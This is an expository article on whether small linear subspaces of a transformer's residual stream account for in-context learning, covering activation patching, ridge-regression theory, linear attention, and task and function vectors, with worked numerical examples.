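# Do low-dimensional linear subspaces fully explain in-context learning in transformers?

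## In-context learning, the residual stream and the subspace claim

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task that it infers from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Several groups studying transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, report that a small number of directions in the model's internal state account for much of this ability. When they copy only the values along those directions from a run with good examples into a run with spoiled ones, the model recovers much of its lost performance. It is still unclear how much it recovers and what explains the rest.

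The name "in-context learning" comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. The prompts typically contained 10 to 100 worked examples, or demonstrations, followed by a query, which is a new input for the model to answer. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. GPT-3 had most of the ability without demonstrations, and they added about seven points. The relevant measurements here concern only this gain.

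The prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:" contains no instruction. To answer "Lima", the model has to infer the format, the kind of answer (a city rather than a currency or language) and the relation between country and city, then apply that relation to Peru. The two demonstrations leave the relation slightly ambiguous, because Paris and Tokyo are both the capitals and the largest cities of their countries. Lima is also both, but Turkey would distinguish the two readings because its capital is Ankara and its largest city is Istanbul.

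The term "in-context learning" also leaves open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises one from its training. Brown and colleagues meant it to cover both. For capitals, recognition is probably enough, because a large model already holds the pair Peru and Lima in its weights and only has to identify the relation from the demonstrations.

### The residual stream and the unembedding

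A transformer splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the largest version of GPT-3, each vector has 12,288 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 in that model, and each layer adds its output to every vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. A layer's output reaches later layers only through this stream.

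Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between positions, and a small feedforward network (MLP), which works on each position separately. For a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, applies a linear function to the residual vectors there, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream at the given position. In the capitals prompt, the vector at the final colon initially contains no information about Peru or capitals, so attention heads have to bring in both.

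After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own row in the matrix, and its logit is the dot product of that row with the final vector. The model gets the query right if the token for "Lima" has the highest logit. In-context learning therefore involves many heads and layers between the demonstrations and the logits.

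There is some reason to expect compact structure along this chain. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single attention head works with a small part of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so different heads can write to non-overlapping parts. They also found that the initial token vectors and the unembedding interact mostly with a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, leaving the rest free for layers to store information.

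### Subspaces and projections

A linear subspace is the set of all vectors you can make by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. In three-dimensional space, a line through the origin is a one-dimensional subspace and a plane through the origin is a two-dimensional one. The directions don't have to line up with individual entries of the vector. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the individual entries have no special meaning. The idea that models store concepts in linear subspaces is called the linear representation hypothesis.

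A projection P takes a vector and returns the part of it that lies in the subspace. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, then P = UUᵀ. With a single unit vector u, Pr = (u·r)u, which is u multiplied by its dot product with r. The remainder, r − Pr, lies in the complement, the set of all vectors perpendicular to the subspace.

Suppose a residual stream had only three dimensions and the information about the task lay along u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). A run with good demonstrations produces the vector r = (5, 5, 1). The dot product of r and u is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so the projection of r onto u is 7u = (4.2, 5.6, 0) and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6, 1). The calculation is the same in a real model, where the residual stream has thousands of dimensions and the subspace has perhaps a few dozen.

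### Activation patching and the recovery rate

Researchers test whether a part of the internal state affects the answer by overwriting it and watching the output. The usual method is activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes as a procedure with two runs. Here, the clean run has demonstrations that show the task consistently. The corrupted run has spoiled demonstrations, for instance with the answers shuffled to give "France: Tokyo, Japan: Paris, Peru:". The experimenter saves the internal states of the clean run, then starts the corrupted run and replaces its state at a chosen layer and position with the saved one. The remaining layers then compute from the altered state.

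A full-state patch replaces the whole residual vector at that layer and position. A subspace patch replaces only the part inside the subspace:

r_patched = r_corr + P(r_clean − r_corr)

Suppose the corrupted run in the three-dimensional example produces (−2, 4, 3). Its dot product with u is 2, compared with 7 in the clean run. The patch adds the difference, 5u, which is (3, 4, 0).

| Run | Part in the subspace | Part in the complement | Whole vector |
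|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (4.2, 5.6, 0) | (0.8, −0.6, 1) | (5, 5, 1) |
| Corrupted | (1.2, 1.6, 0) | (−3.2, 2.4, 3) | (−2, 4, 3) |
| Patched | (4.2, 5.6, 0) | (−3.2, 2.4, 3) | (1, 8, 3) |

The patched vector exactly matches the clean run inside the subspace and the corrupted run outside it. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give the same formula for a single direction and warn that such a patch can work through a direction the model does not normally use.

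Either kind of patch changes one position at one layer, so every earlier position keeps its corrupted state, and attention heads in later layers can still read from those positions. As Heimersheim and Nanda stress, patching also traces only the difference between the two prompts. When the answers are shuffled, a city still follows each colon, so this experiment can't detect whatever part of the model identifies the format.

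The recovery rate puts the result on a scale:

Recovery rate = 100% × (accuracy after the patch − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model answers 80% of queries correctly in clean runs and 30% in corrupted ones, and a subspace patch raises the corrupted figure to 65%. The patch has restored 35 of the 50 lost points, a recovery rate of 70%. The remaining 15 points, or 30% of the loss, are unexplained. Neither share counts the queries that the model still answers correctly in corrupted runs. A patch that lowers accuracy below 30% has a negative recovery rate.

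### Four meanings of "explain"

The claim that subspaces explain in-context learning can mean four different things, and experiments that support one may be irrelevant to another.

The weakest version of the claim is that one can read the task from the subspace. Researchers test this by training a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the task from the internal state. A probe can succeed by memorising which words go with which label, for example, so researchers introduced control tasks with random labels to see how much of its accuracy comes from memory, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts. Even when a probe's accuracy doesn't come from memory, it shows only that the information is present. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond: a good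 enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of the word. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, patching some middle-layer states flipped the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count from those states.

A stronger version of the claim is that copying the subspace is enough to restore the behaviour. Patching the subspace from the clean run into the corrupted run tests this, and the recovery rate measures how far it is true. But a successful patch may not test the whole mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score for "Prize". Patching in the neuron's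 clean output fully restores the behaviour, even though the head has done nothing useful in the corrupted run, because that output already contains the result of the head's work. Similarly, a patch late in a model can restore an answer without showing how the earlier layers extracted the task from the demonstrations.

Another claim is that removing the subspace destroys the behaviour. To test this, the experimenter starts from the clean run and either deletes the projection or overwrites it with the corrupted one. This claim does not follow from the previous one. If two components each suffice to produce an answer, patching in either will restore it, but removing only one will do no harm because the other still works. If the answer needs both, removing either does damage, and patching in only one does not restore the answer. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the intervention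 has to remove all of the targeted information and leave unrelated information intact. Otherwise, a subspace the model uses can look unused because some of the target information survives, or an unused subspace can look essential because the deletion also removed other information.

"Fully explain" requires the strongest version of the claim, that nothing outside the subspace takes part. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a suitable test for proposed circuits in general, which involves corrupting everything outside the circuit, over a wide range of prompts, and checking that the behaviour survives. At a single layer, the subspace patch comes close to this test because it keeps the clean values inside the subspace and leaves the complement and all other positions corrupted. A recovery rate well below 100% is therefore evidence that something outside the subspace matters, unless the subspace was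 poorly estimated or mixing clean and corrupted values itself disrupted the later layers.

Even a rate of 100% would not prove the strongest version of the claim. The complement might hold a second copy of the task information, which the patch would not reveal. We would also still lack a description of the layers that compute the subspace's contents and the layers that turn those contents into a word. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a mechanism, which is the whole causal chain from cause to effect, from a mediator, which is an intermediate point on that chain. In these terms, a subspace at one layer can be an important mediator but only part of the mechanism.

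The best-known recent claim is of this modest kind. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (May 2026), Tang, Jiang and colleagues patched subspaces in factual and translation tasks and concluded that a small subspace is the dominant mediator of the performance that patching can restore. They call this "a concentrated-mediator claim rather than an exclusivity claim" and say they have not recovered the full circuit. They suggest that directions outside the subspace help adjust the model's preferences among answers and distinguish between entities. By their own account, then, the subspace does not fully explain in-context learning. It is harder to settle how much it leaves unexplained and where in the model that remainder arises.

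## What theory predicts: tasks that vary in only a few dimensions

Tang and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect a small subspace. If the tasks in a family differ in only a few numbers, a learner that uses this fact has to infer only those numbers from the demonstrations, and a few directions of its internal state might be enough to represent them. They formalized the first part of this argument, about what the learner has to infer, with a model of in-context learning that contains no transformer.

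### The concept-subspace model

In the model, an input x is a list of d numbers and a task is a list of d weights, w. The correct answer is the weighted sum y = w·x. A prompt consists of M demonstrations that share the same w, followed by a query. The weights have a restricted form:

w = Uβ

The matrix U has d rows and r columns, where the columns are again perpendicular unit vectors and r is much smaller than d. (From here on, r is a number of dimensions, not a residual vector.) U is the same for every task, and only the r numbers in β change. If d is 1,000 and r is 5, five unknown numbers determine all 1,000 of a task's weights. The columns of U span what Tang and colleagues call the concept subspace.

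We can write any input as x = Uz + U⊥t, where z holds its r coordinates in the subspace and t holds its d − r coordinates in the complement. The correct answer is β·z, which does not depend on t.

Ridge regression stands in for the transformer. It chooses the weights ŵ that minimise

(1/M) Σ (yᵢ − ŵ·xᵢ)² + λ‖ŵ‖²

The first part is the average squared error on the demonstrations, and the second is a penalty on large weights, with strength λ. The solution is ŵ = (S + λI)⁻¹ (1/M) Σ xᵢyᵢ, where S = (1/M) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ measures how the input coordinates vary together in the demonstrations. Ridge regression does not use U and treats all d coordinates alike.

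### Regression on r coordinates plus leakage

To see what this learner does inside and outside the subspace, write its weights as ŵ = Uα + U⊥γ and cut S into blocks. S₁₁ covers the relevant coordinates and S₂₂ the irrelevant ones, while S₁₂ and its transpose S₂₁ measure how far the two sets rise and fall together. The ridge solution then satisfies two equations:

(S₁₁ + λI)α + S₁₂γ = S₁₁β

S₂₁α + (S₂₂ + λI)γ = S₂₁β

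With A = S₁₁ + λI, the first equation gives α = β̂ − A⁻¹S₁₂γ, where β̂ = A⁻¹S₁₁β. This β̂ is the answer ridge regression would give if it saw only the r relevant coordinates. Putting α into the second equation gives γ = H⁻¹S₂₁(β − β̂), with H = S₂₂ + λI − S₂₁A⁻¹S₁₂. The prediction for a query is therefore

ŵ·x = β̂·z + (t − S₂₁A⁻¹z)·γ

The first term is a regression on r coordinates, and the second is leakage from outside the subspace. The split is exact for any set of demonstrations. Because γ contains the product of S₂₁ and β − β̂, leakage occurs only if the irrelevant coordinates vary with the relevant ones in the demonstrations and the penalty has pulled β̂ away from the true β.

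Both happen in a small example. Let the subspace be the first of two axes and let β = 2, so the true weights are (2, 0). The demonstrations are (1, 1) and (1, 0), both with y = 2, and λ = 0.1. The first coordinate is 1 in both demonstrations, so S₁₁ = 1 and β̂ = 2/1.1 = 1.818. The other blocks are S₂₁ = S₂₂ = 0.5, so H = 0.373 and γ = 0.5 × 0.182/0.373 = 0.244. Ridge regression gives the weights (1.707, 0.244), even though the second axis is irrelevant to the task.

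| Weights | Average squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights (2, 0) | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| First axis only (1.818, 0) | 0.033 | 0.331 | 0.364 |
| Ridge regression (1.707, 0.244) | 0.044 | 0.297 | 0.341 |

The penalty grows with the square of each weight, so it is smaller for two moderate weights than for one large one. The second coordinate happens to be 1 in the first demonstration, so a weight on it helps to fit that answer. For the query (1, 3), the correct answer is still 2, but ridge regression predicts 2.439, of which 1.818 comes from the regression term and 0.621 from leakage. If the second demonstration had been (1, −1), the two coordinates would have been uncorrelated, S₂₁ would have been zero, and ridge regression would have put no weight on the second axis.

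More demonstrations reduce both kinds of error, but at different rates. Tang and colleagues let the penalty shrink as λ = λ₀/M and assume that relevant and irrelevant coordinates are independent in the population. The estimation error β − β̂ equals λA⁻¹β, so it falls roughly as 1/M. Their bound on the leakage falls only as 1/√M. The matrix H⁻¹ can be as large as 1/λ, which cancels the λ in the estimation error and leaves S₂₁, the chance correlation between independent quantities over M samples, which typically shrinks as 1/√M. This bound is for the worst case. Once M is far larger than d, H is no longer small and the leakage falls faster. If the relevant and irrelevant coordinates are correlated in the population, the leakage bound gains a term that does not shrink with M.

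The theory is attractive because its estimation term depends on r and not on d. But the leakage bound also grows with the total variance of the irrelevant coordinates. If there are 1,000 of them, each with variance 1, the bound contains a factor of about 1,000. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and say that ridge regression cannot avoid it unless that variance is limited.

In an extreme case, a single demonstration has 100 coordinates, all equal to 1, while y is still 2, λ is still 0.1 and the subspace is still the first axis. β̂ remains 1.818, but ridge regression spreads its weight evenly and puts 0.02 on each axis. For a query with 1 in the first coordinate and 0 elsewhere, the correct answer is 2, but ridge regression predicts 0.02. The split is still exact, but the leakage term cancels almost all of a good estimate. β̂ therefore describes a learner that already knows U,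 which ordinary ridge regression does not. Tang and colleagues also describe a learner that does know U, a Bayesian predictor with a prior over β alone, and its predictions don't depend on t.

### Recovering the subspace from several tasks

A learner could find U by comparing tasks. For a task with coordinates β₁, the average of x times y over many examples is ΛUβ₁, where Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. If Λ is known, multiplying by its inverse gives Uβ₁, one vector in the subspace. Tang and colleagues prove that several such vectors recover the whole subspace if the tasks' coordinates span all r dimensions, which takes at least r tasks.

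Suppose each task has a three-dimensional weight vector β, and these vectors all lie in one plane. One task with weights (1, 1, 0) identifies only a line. A second task, with weights (1, −1, 0), identifies the plane, and a third, such as (3, 1, 0), adds no new direction. We have to average within each task because β averages to zero over the whole family, so pooling all the examples would cancel the signal.

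The recovery is "up to rotation", so the basis is not unique. In the example, the first two axes form a basis for the plane, but the two task vectors, scaled to unit length, work equally well. For any rotation matrix R, UR and Rᵀβ give the same weights as U and β, so a single coordinate of β, like a single entry of the residual stream, has no special meaning.

### What the argument assumes

This theory assumes that tasks vary in only a few directions. The algebra would be the same for 500 directions, except that r would be larger, so it gives no reason to think that r is small for capitals, translation or any other language task.

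The theory also does not specify where a transformer would store β. U is a subspace of the inputs and weights in a regression problem, but a patching experiment needs a subspace of the residual stream. Tang and colleagues say their analysis does not show how a transformer implements in-context learning. They hypothesize that at some layer the internal state is a linear function of β̂ plus other material that has little direct effect on the answer, and they designed their patching experiments to test this.

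The hypothesis could easily have been false. Linear attention, a simplified attention layer without the usual softmax weighting, can solve regression problems by computing

ŷ = (1/M) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·Wx)

where x is the query and W is a matrix learned in training. The layer weights each demonstration's answer by a similarity between that demonstration's input and the query, then adds up the results. Its prediction equals that of a learner with an explicit weight vector, yet the vector never appears at any position. A patch at the query would transfer the answer and find no stored task.

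Ridge regression is also a loose proxy for a language model because it predicts a number, while a language model predicts a word. Even the linear attention model studied in *In-context classification* (2026) has a softmax output, which ridge regression lacks.

### How pretraining can teach the subspace

A learner that already knows U is a plausible model of a transformer, which has trained on many tasks before it receives a prompt. Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2025), in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, worked out what a single layer of linear attention learns when all its training tasks lie in one r-dimensional subspace. With long training prompts and enough varied data, the layer mainly averages xᵢyᵢ over the demonstrations to get a crude estimate of the weights, then projects that estimate onto the subspace.

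In the two-axis example, the average of xᵢyᵢ is (2, 1). The projection sets the second entry to zero, leaving the true weights, (2, 0). The trained layer thus removes the irrelevant weight that ridge regression kept. The first entry is exact only because the first coordinate is 1 in both demonstrations.

Takanami and colleagues found two sources of error on top of this signal. One depends on how unusual the task is compared with those in training. The other grows with the part of the crude estimate that lies in the complement, so the projection does not remove that part completely. They derived these results with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that includes a non-rigorous step, and the results closely matched their simulations.

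The layer needs to train on imperfect estimates of the task weights to learn the projection. When Takanami and colleagues trained it on the exact weights instead of estimates from demonstrations, its error on new tasks from the subspace stopped improving. Exact weights have no component outside the subspace, so training on them doesn't teach the layer to suppress the one that estimates from real prompts have at test time.

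In the limit of long training prompts, performance changes sharply when the number of different training tasks reaches r, the minimum in the identifiability result. The layer cannot learn the whole subspace from fewer tasks, but with more than r it does as well on new tasks from the subspace as on the ones it trained on. In the noise-free case, its error then goes to zero as the prompt grows. Takanami and colleagues saw similar trends but no sharp transition when they replaced linear attention with ordinary softmax attention.

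### Tasks outside the trained family

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that linear attention trained on several subspaces generalises to everything in their combined span, including regions where it had no training tasks. A layer trained on tasks along the first axis and tasks along the second can therefore learn a task with weights on both. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, report the same result and show that outside the span, the error rises with the angle between the new task and the training subspace.

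The two-axis example shows the failure outside the span. Suppose the layer projects onto only the first axis, and the new task has weights (0, 2). The answers to (1, 1) and (1, 0) are then 2 and 0, and the average of xᵢyᵢ is (1, 1). Projection turns this average into (1, 0), so the layer's prediction depends only on the first axis, while the correct answer depends only on the second.

Adding demonstrations to the prompt cannot fix this. Takanami and colleagues give a formula for the error on tasks drawn evenly from all d dimensions, scaled so that always answering zero has an error of 1. With no noise and abundant training data, the error approaches 1 − r/d as the prompt grows, where r is the dimension of the subspace. If the subspace covers a tenth of the dimensions, nine tenths of the error from always answering zero remains however long the prompt is. A smaller subspace improves performance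 on the kinds of task seen in training but worsens it on all others.

Real families of tasks usually vary a lot in some directions and a little in others. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives the error of linear attention for any such pattern of variation in pretraining and any other at test. One part of the error measures the misalignment between the two patterns. In a simplified version, each direction contributes its variance among the test tasks divided by its variance among the pretraining tasks. If the pretraining tasks have a variance of 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another, a test variance of 1 contributes 0.25 along the first axis and 4 along the second. The full measure also accounts for noise, prompt length and the limited number of pretraining tasks.

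This measure also worked for a small two-layer transformer with softmax attention, trained on 20-dimensional regression. Across test families, its rank correlation with the error was 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the simplified ratio and 0.39 for centered kernel alignment, a general measure of similarity. Letey and colleagues also found that a wider range of pretraining tasks can increase the error when the test tasks lie along directions that were weak in pretraining. Pretraining on the test family itself is not always best. When there are few distinct pretraining tasks, concentrating them in fewer directions can help, although the error rises again if they cover too little of what the test requires.

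### A second subspace for new tasks

The results so far concern subspaces of task weights, but Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) studied the residual stream in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on sequences from biased dice, linear regression problems or Markov chains (where each symbol depends on the one before). For each familiar task, they took the model's average internal state in long prompts and subtracted the average over all tasks. Three tasks give three such vectors, which sum to zero and form a triangle in a plane.

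On familiar tasks, the state moved within this triangle as the prompt grew, and its position matched a Bayesian calculation of how probable each task was given the evidence so far. Yan and colleagues then moved the state to points they chose. In the regression models, this reduced the gap between the output and the prediction for the chosen mixture of tasks from 2.8 to 1.1, so the plane had a causal role.

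Such a plane is too small for arbitrary new tasks. A six-sided die has five free probabilities, and a smooth readout cannot recover five independent numbers from two. Yan and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on how far the states for new tasks must stray, at worst, from the familiar subspace:

(c − δ)/L − C/(2^(d₀/k) − 1)

d₀ is the number of dimensions in which the correct predictions vary, k is the dimension of the familiar subspace, δ is the largest prediction error, L is how sharply the readout responds to small changes, and c and C are constants. The bound is informative only when d₀ is much larger than k, and it does not determine where the states go.

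To find out, Yan and colleagues gave three main tasks 90% of the training data and divided the rest among a varying number of minor tasks. With few minor tasks, the models treated a new task as a mixture of known ones. With many, they began to compute answers from statistics of the prompt, such as how often each face of the die had come up, and their states for new tasks became nearly orthogonal to the familiar plane. Yan and colleagues searched the complement of that plane for a small subspace that the models needed for new tasks, then disrupted the plane and this subspace in turn. The table gives the damage as a percentage of the improvement from the context, so values above 100% mean that the model did worse than it would have without the context.

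| Training data | Familiar subspace disrupted: main tasks | Familiar subspace disrupted: new tasks | Second subspace disrupted: main tasks | Second subspace disrupted: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211.1% | 12.1% | 4.0% | 95.8% |
| Markov chains | 132.0% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 99.6% |
| Linear regression | 83.6% | −1.0% | 3.0% | 85.4% |

Intervening on random subspaces of the same size did at most 3% damage to new tasks. The intervention on the second subspace subtracted more than the whole projection, which reversed that part of the state rather than just deleting it. Even so, the selectivity is hard to explain if a single subspace serves both kinds of task.

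These models succeed on new tasks where linear attention with a restricted subspace fails, but the results are compatible because they use "new" differently. In the linear models, a new task points in a direction that no training task had. For Yan and colleagues, a new task is one missing from the training list, and their many minor tasks cover the range such tasks come from. A subspace learned in pretraining can therefore be enough for a new task that lies within its span. But a subspace that a researcher estimates from the model's states on a fixed list of tasks may not be enough, because the model can use other directions for a task that isn't on the list.

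Some tasks may have no compact representation. Yan and colleagues also trained a transformer on sequences with a string of balanced brackets hidden among random symbols. Continuing the string requires tracking which brackets are still open. The transformer's states encoded the entire string so far. The count of open brackets left 58–84% of the variance in these states unexplained, while the full string left about 3% unexplained.

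The evidence from pretrained language models is weaker. In 12 models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, Yan and colleagues compared ordinary word tasks, such as antonyms and English-to-French translation, with variants that applied an unnatural change to the input word or the answer. As demonstrations accumulated, states for the ordinary tasks moved towards the matching corner of the triangle, while states for the variants stayed nearly orthogonal to its plane, with Gemma-3-4B as an exception. But almost any unrelated vector is nearly orthogonal to a given plane in a space of thousands of dimensions. Yan and colleagues did not intervene on these models, so it remains open whether a second subspace drives their behaviour.

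## Replacing the demonstrations with one vector

In 2023, researchers removed the demonstrations from the prompts of pretrained language models and inserted a single vector instead. If a model still performs the task, the vector must supply what the model needed from the demonstrations.

### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a transformer handles a prompt in two stages. The early layers turn the demonstrations S into a vector θ that represents the task, and the later layers apply θ to the query x:

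output = f(x; θ(S))

An ordinary prompt does not enforce this division, because attention heads in the early layers can attend to the query and heads in the later layers can attend to the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues enforced it with two runs. In the capitals example, the first prompt would be "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →", where Peru is a dummy query, and the second would be only "Turkey →". After L layers of the second run, the experimenter replaces the residual vector at the arrow with the vector from the same layer at the last arrow of the first run. If the model then answers "Ankara", the vector must have carried the task and not the answer, because it came from a prompt that did not mention Turkey.

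Hendel and colleagues ran the experiment on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights and 18 tasks, all with one-token answers. The tasks included manipulating letters and lists, translating single words, changing a word's grammatical form and recalling facts. The vector worked best at an intermediate layer in every model. It preserved around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompting, while the models reached only 10–20% with neither demonstrations nor a vector.

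The 80–90% is a ratio of accuracies, so it includes queries that the model could have answered without demonstrations. LLaMA 13B averages 15% accuracy without demonstrations, 79% with the task vector and 87% with ordinary prompting. If the prompt without demonstrations replaces the corrupted run, the recovery rate is about 90%. The rate varies widely by task. It is 62% for translating French into English, 97% for capitals and 110% for naming the next letter of the alphabet, where the vector outperformed the demonstrations. In Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model, the rate for translating English into Spanish is only 24%.

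Without demonstrations, the model can identify the task only from the vector, so Hendel and colleagues also inserted vectors into prompts that demonstrated a different task. When the demonstrations showed the past tense and the vector came from a prompt about gerunds ("go → going"), the model produced the correct gerund for 95% of queries. For two other pairs of tasks, its answers were correct for the vector's task on 77% and 78% of queries. The later layers therefore rely mainly on the vector even when they can attend to the demonstrations, at least for these three pairs.

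In LLaMA 13B, the experiment replaces all 5,120 entries of the task vector, so it patches the full state rather than a small subspace. The claim is compact in another sense, because the same point in the residual stream serves for every query. If each of the 18 tasks had one fixed vector, the vectors would span at most 18 dimensions, but so would any 18 vectors. This doesn't show that 1,000 tasks would need fewer than 1,000 dimensions.

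### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from the outputs of attention heads. They used causal mediation analysis, which intervenes on one component at a time and measures the effect on the answer, to find a small set of heads that carry the task. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task and added up the averages:

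v = Σ āₕ

Here āₕ is the average output of head h, and the sum covers only the selected heads. Adding the function vector to the residual vector triggered the task in a prompt without demonstrations, and also in ordinary text that did not resemble the original prompts.

Adding v moves the state by the same amount in the same direction for every query, so each task uses only one dimension. Replacing the state, as Hendel and colleagues did, also removes whatever the model had already stored at that position, which can be an advantage. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) found that task vectors tended to work better than function vectors in later layers. They suggest that addition comes too late there to correct what earlier layers have computed.

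Yanaka and Yamamoto also measured how much of the few-shot performance each method preserves. One task was to pick out the negating word in a sentence, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often". They kept only the queries that a model answered correctly with ten demonstrations, then removed the demonstrations and inserted a vector. At the best layers, GPT-J-6B still answered about 90% of these queries correctly and Qwen3-4B about 80%. Function vectors worked well in middle layers and task vectors in late ones. Like the 80–90% that Hendel and colleagues reported, these figures do not subtract the model's accuracy without a vector.

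### A vector that acts like one demonstration

Injecting one vector can replace the demonstrations in many simple tasks, but these experiments don't show what the vector contains. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that the vector works as a single demonstration formed from a weighted sum of the original ones.

They derived this idea from linear attention models trained on prompts in which a separator stands between each input and its answer. In their analysis, the first layer joins each input to its answer. At the separators, it also forms weighted sums over the demonstrations:

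x̃ = Σ βᵢxᵢ and ỹ = Σ βᵢyᵢ

If we insert this pair into a prompt that contains only a query, the remaining layers receive what looks like a prompt with one demonstration, x̃ → ỹ.

Some evidence suggests that language models do something similar. Dong and colleagues measured how strongly the connections between tokens affected the loss in Llama-7B. They found that just before the layer where task vectors work best, the final arrow drew on the answers of all the demonstrations. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) reports that a function vector is approximately a sum of signals from the individual demonstrations, and that models learn to give clear ones more weight than ambiguous ones.

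A merged demonstration can be better than a typical one. In Llama-13B, a task vector from ten demonstrations scored 85% on grammatical tasks, compared with 56% for a prompt with one ordinary demonstration. On factual tasks, the task vector scored 69% and the single demonstration 70%. The 2026 conference version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* accordingly describes the task vector as a "representative" demonstration. A single pair such as France and Paris leaves the relation ambiguous, while a sum over ten pairs can emphasise what they have in common.

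But merging also loses information. Suppose a linear model predicts Wx, where W is now a matrix because the answers are vectors. If W starts at zero and the model takes one step of gradient descent on the squared error over M demonstrations, the result is

W = (η/M) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ

where η is the step size. A single layer of linear attention can make the same prediction, so researchers often describe in-context learning as a form of gradient descent.

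Each term yᵢxᵢᵀ is a matrix of rank one, so its outputs are all multiples of yᵢ. A sum of several terms can have a higher rank. Dutta, Ansari and Das (2025), in *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation*, prove that k demonstrations give an update whose rank is at most k or the dimension of the token vectors, whichever is smaller. A merged demonstration gives ỹx̃ᵀ, up to a constant, which has rank one no matter how many demonstrations were merged.

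A linear map needs rank at least two to swap two independent vectors. If a rank-one map W sends x to y and y to x, then both x and y are outputs of W. The outputs of a rank-one map are all multiples of one vector, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c is 1 or −1. A rank-one map can therefore swap x and y only if y = x or y = −x.

A rank-two map is enough to show how merging demonstrations can fail. Let x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1), and suppose the prompt has the two demonstrations x → y and y → x. The sum yxᵀ + xyᵀ has rank two and swaps the two entries of any vector, so it reproduces both demonstrations. If we merge the demonstrations first, with weights 0.8 and 0.2, we get x̃ = (0.8, 0.2) and ỹ = (0.2, 0.8). The map ỹx̃ᵀ then sends x to (0.16, 0.64) and y to (0.04, 0.16). Both outputs point mostly towards y, so the model answers x correctly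 and y incorrectly. With equal weights, both outputs are (0.25, 0.25), which points equally towards x and y.

### Tasks that run in both directions

To test this limit, Dong and colleagues combined ordinary tasks with their reverses. In a prompt such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the model must change the case of each letter, whichever case it starts in. Every query still has one correct answer because the input shows which direction applies.

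The table gives their results for Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. Each cell lists the accuracy of ordinary prompting, then the accuracy with a task vector, both in percent.

| Pair | Forward only | Reverse only | Both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 100 / 91 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 55 |
| English and French | 83 / 84 | 82 / 70 | 54 / 35 |
| English and Italian | 84 / 78 | 82 / 74 | 70 / 47 |
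| English and Spanish | 92 / 88 | 89 / 75 | 64 / 43 |
| Present and gerund | 99 / 95 | 100 / 97 | 80 / 41 |
| Present and past | 98 / 91 | 99 / 96 | 52 / 33 |
| Present and past perfect | 82 / 82 | 94 / 65 | 55 / 33 |
| Singular and plural | 88 / 78 | 94 / 89 | 76 / 51 |

Changing case is the clearest example. Ordinary prompting scores 100% on the mixed task, but the task vector scores only 55%, close to what the merged demonstration in the two-entry example would achieve. Dong and colleagues found that the model still produced the right letter but did not distinguish between upper and lower case. The other rows are less clear because the model has trouble with some mixed tasks even when it can read every demonstration: ordinary prompting scores only 52–55% on three of them. Still, the task vector keeps only 51–67% of ordinary prompting's accuracy on the mixed tasks, compared with at least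 69%, and usually much more, on the one-way tasks.

The two exceptions were copying a letter and giving a word's antonym, where the task vector still worked. Dong and colleagues match these to the two swaps that a rank-one map can perform, y = x for copying and y = −x for antonyms.

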